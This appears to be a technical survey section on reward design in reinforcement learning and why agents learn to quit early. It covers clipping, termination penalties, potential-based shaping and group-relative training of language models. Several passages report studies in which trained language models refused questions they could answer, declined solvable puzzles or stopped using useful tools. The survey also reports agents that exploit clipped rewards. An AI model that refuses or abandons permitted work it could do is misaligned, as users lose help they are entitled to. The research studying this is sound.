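The traditional answer is to give the robot a bonus for every step it stays upright, but this can teach it to stand still, as it did in Pardo and colleagues' experiments. legged_gym, the software released by Rudin and colleagues, has a setting called only_positive_rewards that raises the total reward at each step to zero if it is negative, so falling never scores better than carrying on. According to a comment in the original code, the setting is meant to avoid early termination, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

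LeggedGym-Ex, a later project based on legged_gym, still turns the setting on by default in *legged_robot_config.py*. Its *legged_robot.py* adds any termination penalty after the clipping, so clipping can't erase it. But the penalty defaults to zero, so a robot whose reward is clipped to zero at every step loses no reward by falling.

With clipping, once a step's total falls below zero, worse behaviour doesn't lower the reward any further, and better behaviour may not raise it. If a robot's penalties come to 2 on some step, raising its speed reward from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the clipped total at zero. Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two behaviours. Suppose a robot earns 1 for speed on each of two steps. A smooth gait with a penalty of 0.6 on both steps totals 0.8. A gait with no penalty on one step and a penalty of 5 on the other totals −3 without clipping, but 1 + 0 = 1 with it, so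 the robot gets more reward by concentrating its rough movement in a single step.

A designer may not see this in the training logs. The code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* logs each reward term before it clips the total, so the logs can show large penalties that had no effect on learning.

Clipping may also help for reasons mostly unrelated to early endings. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) reports that a controller for a Franka robot arm failed with the raw reward and succeeded with a clipped one. In the successful run, the learned value estimates were highest around the target.

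In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025) use a softer rule, multiplying a step's total reward by 0.25 when it is negative to stop the penalties from dominating. Worse behaviour still gets a lower reward, but the total can still be negative, so the rule weakens the incentive to fall without removing it. In the running example, this rule would cut the step penalty to 0.05, and an agent at step 5 would stay if its chance of rescue were above 7.5%, rather than 30%.

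Other designers multiply instead of subtracting. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, add up the positive terms and the negative terms separately and set

total = positive sum × exp(0.2 × negative sum).

The second factor is 1 when there are no penalties and shrinks towards 0 as they grow. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) use the same form in *Walk These Ways*, with 0.02 in place of 0.2. They were concerned that a robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if penalties overwhelmed the task reward. The table compares the four rules for a step with a task reward of 1.

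| Rule | Penalties of 0.5 | Penalties of 2 | Penalties of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 0.5 | −1 | −7 |
| Subtract, then clip at zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract, then quarter any negative total | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| Multiply by exp(0.2 × negative sum) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Multiplying keeps the total above zero, and every extra penalty still lowers it. The reduction shrinks, though, as the penalties grow or the task reward falls. A robot that is making no progress has a task reward near zero, so violent movements barely lower its total.

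The form also needs a positive task reward. If the task reward is negative, the shrinking factor moves it closer to zero, so extra penalties raise the total. Ji and colleagues say their reward is always positive. One of the terms they count as positive can fall below zero when the robot lifts its feet after a command to stand still, but the other positive terms normally outweigh it.

Ji and colleagues also subtract 10 points when any part of the robot other than its knees and feet touches the ground. A robot that tracks its commands perfectly receives about 6 points per step before the shrinking factor, so the penalty is smaller than the reward for two such steps. It mainly affects the behavior of an unskilled robot, which has little future reward to lose.

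Rudin and colleagues handled time limits as Pardo and colleagues recommend. They restarted every robot after 20 seconds but kept the estimate of its future reward. Keeping the estimate raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% compared with treating the restart as a real ending.

All of these rules have produced robots that walk well in the real world. Ji and colleagues' robot ran at up to 3.75 metres per second, and Plozza and colleagues' robot climbed 17.5-centimetre steps without a failure. But these experiments don't compare the rules on the same robot, so they don't show which rule works best.

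### Charging violations against future reward

A robot that falls loses its future reward, and a designer can use the same loss to discourage smaller faults. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalties with limits on quantities such as torque, joint speed and contact force. When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm multiplies its reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. For learning purposes, this is the same as ending the episode with probability δ, but the simulated robot carries on, so it can learn how to recover.

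The size of δ depends on how badly the robot breaks the limit compared with the worst recent violations. If it breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts. For limits that the robot must never break, such as those on body or knee collisions, δ can reach 1. For the others, the maximum starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.25 over training, which lets the robot explore while it is still unskilled.

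A violation therefore takes away a fraction δ of the value of the robot's future. A robot that expects 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 has a future worth 100 points, so it loses 25 points from a violation with δ = 0.25. If its future is worth only 4 points, it loses 1. If its future is worth −20 points, it gains 5, because the violation removes a quarter of the expected losses. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative.

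They suggest that this loses no generality, since a designer can add a constant to any reward that has a lower limit. That seems right for a robot that should walk indefinitely, but in a task with a finish line the constant may make the agent stall. In the running example with a step penalty of 0.2, an agent at step 5 with a 20% chance of rescue has an expected future reward of −1, so it would gain by breaking a limit. With a step reward of zero, its expected future reward is 2, and it would lose up to 2 points by breaking a limit. An agent with a 1% chance would lose at most 0.1, so the deterrent is weakest when the attempt is going badly.

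In simulation on flat ground, a robot trained with CaT earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A robot trained with a method that builds the constraints into the training algorithm earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Two stricter versions of CaT learned nothing. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other set the maximum δ to 1 for every limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so under these versions it never receives any reward to learn from.

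They also tested CaT on a real four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. One version received a reward for matching the commanded speed. It succeeded in 79% of attempts overall, but it often would not climb the stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. Another version treated a failure to match the speed as one more violation. It climbed the stairs sideways in 85% of attempts and succeeded in 91% overall, although it exceeded the torque limit more often (1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5%). A plausible reason is that a robot standing in front of the stairs kept all its future reward in the first version but lost part of it in the second.

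Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study a related case in which the terminations are real and external, such as a passenger stopping a self-driving car. The passenger's discomfort builds up, and the chance of a stop rises with it. The agent estimates this chance and discounts its future rewards accordingly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never gains from a stop. If it received a penalty for every minute on the road, the same method could teach it to make the passenger uncomfortable, because a stop would end the penalties.

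Other robotics groups have used CaT. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a widely used training library, cites a 2025 study that added CaT to the library to train robots to push objects.

### Shaping that cancels out

Non-negative rewards keep the agent from quitting early but risk making it stall. Another approach allows step rewards of either sign but makes them add up to the same total whatever the agent does. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes this approach and is the source of the "potential-based" condition that Krakovna and colleagues mention.

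The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually measures progress. On each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the extra rewards are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

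The potential of each state in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, it is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the interaction never ends and the potential is bounded, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The extra rewards then add the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of extra reward based on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in at least some environments.

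When episodes end, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can affect it by choosing where and when to stop. Grześ examined this case in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The solution is to set the potential to zero at every ending, whether the agent has succeeded, failed or reached a real deadline.

The running example, without step penalties or discounting, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 10 at the goal. At step 5 the plan has faltered, but the agent appears to be more than halfway to the goal and its potential is 6. It can quit now or attempt a rescue that has a 20% chance of working. The attempt requires going back, and if it fails, the agent ends in a state with a potential of 1.

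| Ending | Prize | Total shaping if endings keep their potential | Total shaping if endings have potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at step 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Stay and succeed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay and fail | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If endings keep their potential, quitting returns 6 and staying returns 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8, so the agent quits to keep its reward for progress. If endings have a potential of zero, quitting adds 0 − 6 = −6 on the last step, which cancels everything the agent had gained from shaping. Quitting then returns 0 and staying returns 2, the same as with no shaping. The agent also loses its accumulated shaping when it succeeds, because a success that kept its potential would in effect be worth more than the designer intended.

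At a time limit that exists only for convenience, the software should keep the next state's potential along with its estimated value.

The theorem covers only the best policy, not what the agent does before finding it. Designers often use the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential. If a robot falls when it is 8 metres from the goal, the episode moves to an ending, where the potential is 0, and the robot receives 0 − (−8) = +8 on its last step. This bonus makes no difference over the whole episode, but a bootstrapping algorithm compares it with its current estimate of the state's value, which may start near zero. The algorithm can therefore treat falling as a success early in training. Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the endings avoids this. For example, if the potential is 10 minus the distance, the same fall gives −2.

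A designer can also remove the guiding reward during training instead of cancelling its effect. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* uses an extra reward for only the first few training iterations, so that it doesn't constrain the final behaviour. This method doesn't require a potential function, but it doesn't prevent the agent from learning to quit while the reward is active. An agent that does so may not gather the experience it needs to learn to keep trying.

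### Costs that should not cancel

The extra rewards in potential-based shaping always add up to the same total. This is the method's strength but also its main limitation, because the extra rewards can't make the agent prefer a fast success to a slow one, or a gentle movement to a violent one.

One can see this by trying to build a step penalty from a potential. With γ = 0.99, let every state except the endings have a potential of 20. Each ordinary step then adds 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2, the penalty in the running example. The last step adds 0 − 20 = −20, whether the agent succeeds, fails or quits. Discounted to the start, these rewards total −20 for an episode of any length. The agent has no reason to quit, because the −20 for ending equals the discounted total of receiving −0.2 on every step forever. It also has no reason to hurry, except that discounting makes a later prize worth less.

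The earlier rule of penalizing a failed agent for its unused steps is a partial version of this. It makes the total step penalty the same for every failure, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by quitting early. Successful agents aren't penalized for unused steps, so they still earn more reward by finishing sooner.

This limitation is serious for walking robots. Margolis and Agrawal note that gaits learned from the task reward alone have not been shown to work on real robots. Extra rewards for smoothness, foot clearance and low energy use make up for differences between the simulator and the real world. These rewards are supposed to change the best policy, so shaping that cancels out and leaves that policy unchanged would defeat their purpose.

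The choice therefore depends on what a step reward is for. A reward for getting closer to the goal is a hint, so a designer can make it potential-based and let it cancel without losing anything. An energy penalty has to remain in the total because the designer wants the agent to save energy. That penalty may still lead the agent to quit early, which is sometimes correct. In the running example, if the step penalty reflects real energy use, an agent with a 20% chance of rescue is right to stop.

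## The case for keeping penalties but never using them alone

One reason to keep a penalty is that some actions have real downsides, such as using energy. Some researchers also argue that penalties can teach an agent faster than rewards, or teach it things that a reward for success cannot. On this view, early quitting comes from how a designer combines penalties with episode endings and other rewards. The simplest example is a reward made up entirely of penalties.

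### A reward of −1 until the goal

As in the maze described earlier, the minimum-time reward gives the agent −1 on every step until it reaches the goal. Martin and colleagues proved that their idealised agents seek death when all rewards are negative, as they are here. The negative rewards do no harm in this case because the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal.

A per-step penalty can favor failure if failing also ends the episode. Suppose a walking robot receives −1 per step and needs 50 steps to reach the goal, but can end the episode by falling at step 3. Falling returns −3 and a perfect walk returns −50, so falling is the better policy however skilled the robot becomes. Without discounting, the goal would need an added reward of more than 47 to reverse the ranking. Quitting at the start, if the robot has that action, would return even more than falling because it avoids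 nearly all the penalties.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which an episode ends only when the robot reaches the goal. If time runs out, the software moves the robot to a new starting position, leaves the goal where it was, and continues the episode after deducting the reset time. In the paper's example, the time limit is 100 steps and a reset counts as 20 steps. A robot that runs out of time three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps gets a return of −3 × 120 − 25 = −385. A designer could treat a fall in the same way. The robot that falls at step 3 would then get a return of about −3 − 20 − 50 = −73, so it would do better to walk.

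Vasan and colleagues compared this reward with two others on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. The guiding reward penalised distance from the target and gave 1 point per step inside it. The contact reward gave only that point. The table shows how many steps the trained arms took to reach the target, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Reward | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
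| Guiding | 56.9 | 70.2 |
| Contact | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| Minimum-time | 18.5 | 43.0 |

The minimum-time arms learned more slowly and less steadily, but they ended up fastest and stayed on the target longest. Part of this advantage may come from the definition of success. A minimum-time episode ended only when the arm was on the target and almost still, whereas the other two rewards did not require it to stop.

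The same reward also taught four real robots to reach targets using camera images, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience. Making the goal the only way to end an episode removes the reason to quit, but the agent still has to find the goal. The robots learned because they sometimes reached it by chance before training. Vasan and colleagues estimate that ten chance successes in 20,000 steps are enough, and that the time limit strongly affects how many occur. In a simulated task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, random movements succeeded about 47 times with a limit of 10 steps and less than once, on average, with a limit of 5,000.

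### How step penalties speed up learning

In small problems, a step penalty can help the agent find the goal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) used a row of 60 positions with the agent at the left end and the goal at the right. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each state, and it learned faster with a penalty of 1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal.

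All the estimates start at zero. If only the goal gives a reward, they stay at zero until the agent reaches it by accident, so the agent wanders at random. With a step penalty, the estimate for an action falls below zero once the agent tries it. Untried actions then look better, so the agent moves systematically into places it hasn't visited. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Koenig and Simmons that, in tasks without randomness, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states when only the goal gives a reward. With a step penalty, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

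The penalty also makes mistakes easier to detect. With γ = 0.95, a wasted move at the start of the row delays a prize of 1 by one step, which lowers its value by only 0.0024. Under the step penalty, the same mistake adds another −1 at the end of the walk, worth 0.0485 when discounted to the start, so the difference between a good move and a bad one is twenty times as large.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a similar benefit in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a penalty on every step, exploration no longer limited learning, and randomly returning the car to its starting point barely changed how fast the agent learned.

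In both tasks the goal is the only exit. If the row of 60 positions had a quit action at the start worth 0, quitting would be worth more than walking to the goal, which would return about −19 after discounting. The agent would find the quit action quickly because it tends to try untested actions. Russell and Norvig's grid does have a bad exit, and when Sowerby and colleagues computed rewards for fast learning on it, their method lowered the step penalty from 0.04 to 0.022 and left the bad exit's penalty at 1. A step penalty also doesn't always produce the fastest learning. *Tiered Reward* (2022) reports faster learning on several small tasks with rewards that rise through levels of progress than with −1 per step and +1 at the goal.

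### Learning when every attempt fails

Language models trained by group-relative methods don't explore by filling in a table of estimates, but penalties can help them for another reason. In *RLVP*, Bojie Li and Noah Shi start from the fact that such a model learns only from differences between attempts in the same group. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ an additional score for the agent's conduct, and β the weight on that score. The variance of the total reward within a group is then

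Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ).

If all attempts fail or all succeed, O is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero and the model can learn only from differences in Φ. On a chain of file operations, 65% of training updates under the outcome reward alone came from groups in which every attempt failed and the model learned nothing.

A score for partial progress helps only if some attempts make progress. On a set of software-repair tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model passed none of the hidden tests in 156 attempts, so a reward for the share of tests passed would have taught it nothing. Penalties are more reliable because an untrained model usually breaks a given rule in some attempts and not in others.

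A penalty also has to differ between attempts to affect what the agent learns. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a deduction of 0.05 for each speaking turn. Every candidate reply in a group receives the same deduction, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average and doesn't discourage speaking. A penalty for each step doesn't cancel, because attempts differ in length, but when every attempt in a group fails, it favours the shortest.

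A penalty for breaking a rule gives the model more to learn, but it also creates the inaction trap that Li and Shi warn about. In a group of failed attempts, one that does nothing breaks no rules, so it scores above the group's average.

The method keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. These rules cover conduct that the outcome reward does not measure, such as calling a customer outside business hours. A violation lowers the score of the tokens that produced the action, while an action that meets an obligation receives a credit. The algorithm normalises the outcome and conduct scores separately before combining them.

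Attaching the penalty to a bad action helps prevent early quitting because, unlike a penalty applied after failure, it discourages that action directly without discouraging the agent from starting the task. When Li and Shi added the same scores to the total return instead, the model needed about twice as many episodes to learn the file-operations task.

### Four rules for using a penalty

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments. A penalty should target a specific action that a program can recognise as wrong, never a lack of progress. The outcome reward must remain the main reason to act. Each penalty needs a matching credit for the correct alternative, so the model learns what to do instead. The model must sometimes take the correct action during training, and the test for that action must be hard to game. They meet the last rule by adding a few scripted demonstrations, and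 they phase out the conduct scores once the model follows the conduct rules.

The need for demonstrations was clearest in a task where the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes, because a reward can't reinforce an action the model never takes. After a single demonstration, the model learned to succeed every time on new examples.

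Li and Shi's comparison of five reward signals for theorem proving supports the rule against using a penalty alone. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model three times with each signal to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With only a penalty for erroneous steps, the success rate collapsed to almost zero in all three runs. When they added credit for good steps, it still collapsed in two runs but reached 100% in the third. No run collapsed with the three signals that had no penalties. One gave credit for any valid step, another for progress towards the goal, and the last for progress only if the proof was eventually completed.

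These results are worse for penalties than the paper's title suggests. The sweep shows that a penalty alone is dangerous and that adding a credit doesn't reliably make it safe. However, it did not test the remedy Li and Shi recommend, combining an error penalty with a reward for completed proofs.

The airline-service test shows that even a reasonable rule can lead to inaction. A 4-billion-parameter model acted as a customer-service agent, and the outcome reward depended on whether it handled the request correctly. When Li and Shi added generic rules, such as confirming before making certain calls, the model stopped making the risky calls, and its performance collapsed within a few training iterations. Task-specific rules, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse when Li and Shi phased them out early. On average, however, none of the rules did better than the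 outcome reward alone. The rules specified which changes the airline allowed, but not which change the customer wanted.

The best result for penalties comes from TerminalBench, where a 4-billion-parameter model works through a command line. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Outcome reward only | With conduct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
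| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The model became both more careful and more active, which is evidence against the idea that penalties always make an agent passive. But success was rare either way, and the difference in success rates is within the variation between runs. The experiment can't show whether the penalties would reduce success for a model that usually completes these tasks. In a similar experiment on fixing software bugs, the conduct scores raised productive actions from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, yet the model fixed no bugs. Part of that increase was inevitable because the credits directly rewarded some of those actions.

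All of the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, most comparisons used two to five runs, and Li and Shi caution that effect sizes in the theorem-proving sweep are noisy. One of their early experiments suggested a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the result reversed when they repeated it. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls for customers, so Li has a commercial interest in the method. Li and Shi directed a coding agent, Claude Code, which ran the experiments and wrote the paper. These limitations don't make the variance argument wrong, since it is simple arithmetic, but the experimental results need independent replication.

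### Is quitting the best policy, or a trap?

The two collapsed runs in the theorem-proving sweep used the same reward function as the run that reached 100%. If completing proofs earned more credit than doing nothing, as seems likely, those runs failed to find a better policy. This differs from Russell and Norvig's grid with a large step penalty, where the agent walks into the bad exit because nothing else scores higher.

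An agent may therefore learn to quit early for either of two reasons. Quitting may be the best policy under the given reward, in which case more training only makes the agent quit more consistently. Or, as in the invented figures for Irpan's room, a skilled agent would score higher by trying, but the current one never gets enough practice to become skilled.

In the running example, suppose a plan takes all 20 steps and a trained agent could succeed 80% of the time. With a step penalty of 0.2, the trained agent would return 8 − 4 = 4 on average, so trying is the best policy. An untrained agent that succeeds 10% of the time returns 1 − 4 = −3, so it learns to quit for 0, even though trying would be better once it was trained. With a step penalty of 0.6, even the trained agent returns 8 − 12 = −4, so quitting is the best policy. In both cases the training log shows an agent that gives up at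 once.

A designer can often tell the cases apart by calculating the return of a policy known to work, such as a human demonstration or a hand-written controller. If that policy scores higher than quitting, the agent has failed to learn something. If it scores lower, the reward is at fault, and more training won't help.

| Remedy | When quitting is the best policy | When quitting is a trap |
|---|---|---|
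| Make the goal the only exit | Works | Prevents quitting, but the agent must still find the goal |
| Withhold penalties from failed attempts | Works if every success keeps a positive return | Removes the pressure to quit, but gives no guidance |
| Charge for failure | Works if the charge is large enough | Weak in groups where every attempt fails |
| Zero or positive step rewards | Works, but may cause stalling | Removes the pressure to quit |
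| Potential-based shaping | Has no effect | Can guide the agent to its first successes |
| Demonstrations, or practice before penalties | Wears off with further training | Works if the agent becomes skilled enough |

The failure penalty does little against a trap because group-relative training compares attempts with each other. If every attempt fails, each receives the same failure penalty, so it cancels out like the speaking deduction, and any step penalties still favour the shortest failure. The failure penalty starts to matter when at least one attempt succeeds. An outcome reward has the same limitation, so keeping one doesn't always protect the agent from the inaction trap.

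### A model that refuses questions it can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a common scoring rule for discouraging false answers. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. The best policy under this rule is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or about 82% when λ is 4.5. In their experiments, a language model instead learned to refuse nearly everything.

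In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The first token of each response was in effect either "answer" or "refuse", so the exact probability of each could be measured. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer the same questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

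The hard questions caused this because the model's tendency to answer was partly shared across questions. Each penalty for a wrong answer to a hard question also made the model less likely to answer easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a comparison run, the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%.

Once the model mostly refuses, it has great difficulty recovering. If it answers with probability P, the size of the update to that choice is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.00002 at the 0.002% that the model eventually reached. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that its pull back towards that model contains the same factor and disappears at the same time. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards 0, because refusing is better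 than the losses the model made at the start, so the training curve looks like progress.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast, then answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. Its median probability of answering later returned to 100%, which confirms that the reward had favoured answering those questions all along. This recovery was seen in a single run, and the smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps.

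Changing the size of the penalty may not help. Suppose the agent answers in one of a group of 16 attempts and refuses in the other 15. After group-relative normalisation, the answer's advantage is about 3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. Training then favours answering whenever the agent is more than 50% likely to be correct, even if the designer chose a penalty that should have set that threshold at 82%.

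Che and colleagues' repair resembles the minimum-time reward because it removes the option to give up during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it earns reward for correct answers and accurate confidence. The designer sets a confidence threshold for answering only after training. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

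A model can also fall into the opposite trap and keep answering questions it should refuse. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so refusing a hopeless question scores better. But models trained to be helpful almost never refuse, so they have few chances to learn this. The developers turned failed attempts into artificial examples of refusal, much as Li and Shi used demonstrations to teach the opposite lesson.

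### Agents that stop using their tools

For a language-model agent, giving up often means skipping a tool and guessing. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine and added a fixed penalty for searching to the outcome reward. The model searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. Because the outcome reward was there throughout, the rule "never use a penalty alone" is not sufficient. The penalty also broke Li and Shi's first rule, since searching is not in itself a mistake.

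*SAAS* penalises only unnecessary searches, only in fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving under the outcome reward. With this delay, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% accuracy and 1.13 searches per question. When Tang and colleagues applied the same penalties from the start, it averaged 40.9% and 0.95 searches. Both runs ended under the same reward, which suggests that the early penalties kept the model from learning to search well.

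Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, adjust the penalty to the difficulty of each question instead of waiting. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−βk),

where d is the share of attempts that failed, k is the number of tool calls beyond the fewest in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If 15 of 16 attempts fail, extra calls can reduce the reward by at most about 6%. If all of them succeed, the full penalty applies. Across nine benchmarks, their models made about a fifth fewer tool calls than models trained with ordinary GRPO and were also more accurate. However, the method also forces some attempts to work without tools and changes the weight of individual tokens, so the adjusted penalty may deserve only part of the credit.

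Even a mild penalty may discourage useful searches. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes a test in which a correct answer earned 10% less reward if the model had used any tool. Searching should still increase the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than about a ninth, for example from 50% to 56%. Yet the results suggested a "tool-shy" policy that searched too little on questions that needed outside knowledge. Rewarding the search process caused the opposite problem, with the model using tools on nearly every question.

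A fall in tool use doesn't prove that penalties caused it, or that anything has gone wrong. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that answered questions about images almost stopped using its tools under ordinary training, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. In *ParaVT* (2026), a video model went from 2.5 tool calls per attempt to none in seven training steps. A penalty for skipping the tools kept the model using them, although many responses were still badly formatted. The *ParaVT* result is a counterexample to the advice never to penalise inaction.

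*RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans how to make chemical compounds, also penalises not trying. An attempt that never makes a valid tool call scores −1.5, while a genuine attempt that fails scores −1. A complete plan scores 1, minus deductions for excessive searching and complexity, which apply only to successes. If three attempts in a group of four fail genuinely and the fourth never tries, the genuine failures each have an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth has about −1.73. Training then pushes the model towards trying even though no attempt has succeeded, which a uniform penalty for failure can't do.

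Penalties for unproductive actions can also work, despite Li and Shi's warning. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise any step that returns an observation the agent has already seen in the same episode. Without this penalty, their agents often repeated an impossible action in simulated household tasks until they ran out of steps. Adding it to the task reward reduced these loops and raised success rates both there and in a simulated online shop. Dupty and colleagues argue that the agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, but an agent that can end the episode at will can also avoid it by quitting.

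## How to tell a lost cause from a hard one

An agent should stop repeating an impossible action before time runs out, but it should keep working on a hard but solvable task. Halfway through an attempt, the two cases can look the same to both the agent, which must decide whether to stop, and the trainer, who must decide which penalties apply.

### When declining scores better than answering

Language models make the agent's decision easy to study because they can stop harmlessly by answering "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth

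p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L,

which is above 0 only when p is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% at L = 1, 83% at L = 5, 91% at L = 10 and about 95% at L = 20. At L = 0, a guess never scores worse than declining, so the model has no reason to decline. The penalty L works like the failure charge for an agent that can refuse a task at no cost.

While a model is working on a problem, p is the chance that it will be right if it continues. In the general formulation in *Knowing When to Quit*, the model can decline at any token for a fixed reward. Declining is better than continuing exactly when that reward is larger than the value of continuing. A model that underestimates what another thousand tokens would achieve therefore stops too soon, even if it applies this rule correctly.

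### Logic puzzles with a penalty for mistakes

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tried stating the scoring rule in the prompt. They gave 1,273 medical questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. None of the models declined any of the questions.

They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must use their statements to work out who is lying. The training set had 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters, about two thirds of them easy and one third hard. The table shows how the model behaved after training with each penalty.

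| Penalty L | Threshold for answering | Wrong answers | Declined, easy puzzles | Declined, hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 15% | almost none | almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 50% to 83% | below 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | 91% | below 1% | about 10% | over 95% |
| 20 | 95% | none | all | all |

With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80, but by step 300 it was answering about 90% of them again. With a penalty of 20, its answer rate never recovered.

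Training at L = 20 collapsed into declining every puzzle, even though a better policy existed. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained at L = 10 and scored it with a penalty of 20. It averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that always declines scores 0. In a separate experiment on medical questions, the model trained at L = 10 declined 99.6% of them, which may have been the right choice. The most accurate of the other models, trained at L = 5, was right on 87% of the questions it chose to answer, below the 91% threshold for L = 10.

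The models also learned to write shorter answers, but this may be due to the extra penalty for long answers rather than the penalty for mistakes. An answer longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong and lost a further L/2, for a total loss of 1.5L. Before training, 90% of answers to hard puzzles and 25% of answers to easy ones hit that limit. At L = 20, a 25% chance of overrunning means an average loss of 7.5 points, far more than the reward of 1 could offset. Early in training, the model was therefore much better off declining even the easy puzzles, which may explain why it got stuck doing so.

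### Declining problems the model can solve

Some of the refusals were mistakes. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the model trained at L = 10 often declined but the model trained without a penalty usually solved. On two of these, the unpenalised model was right 86% to 88% of the time, which is below the 91% threshold, so declining was reasonable. On the other three, it was right at least 98% of the time, yet the penalised model declined in 69% to 78% of its attempts. The model trained at L = 1 also declined one puzzle 53% of the time, although the unpenalised model solved it 84% of the time, well above the 50% threshold.

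The model's written reasoning gives a hint about why it refused. In 59% of 44 refusals that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model cited time or effort, with remarks such as "This is taking too long". Only 14% followed reasoning that had reached an impasse. The refusals on solvable puzzles read much like the others. The prompt included an instruction to decline if the model couldn't find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens, so the model may have been following that instruction as much as being cautious.

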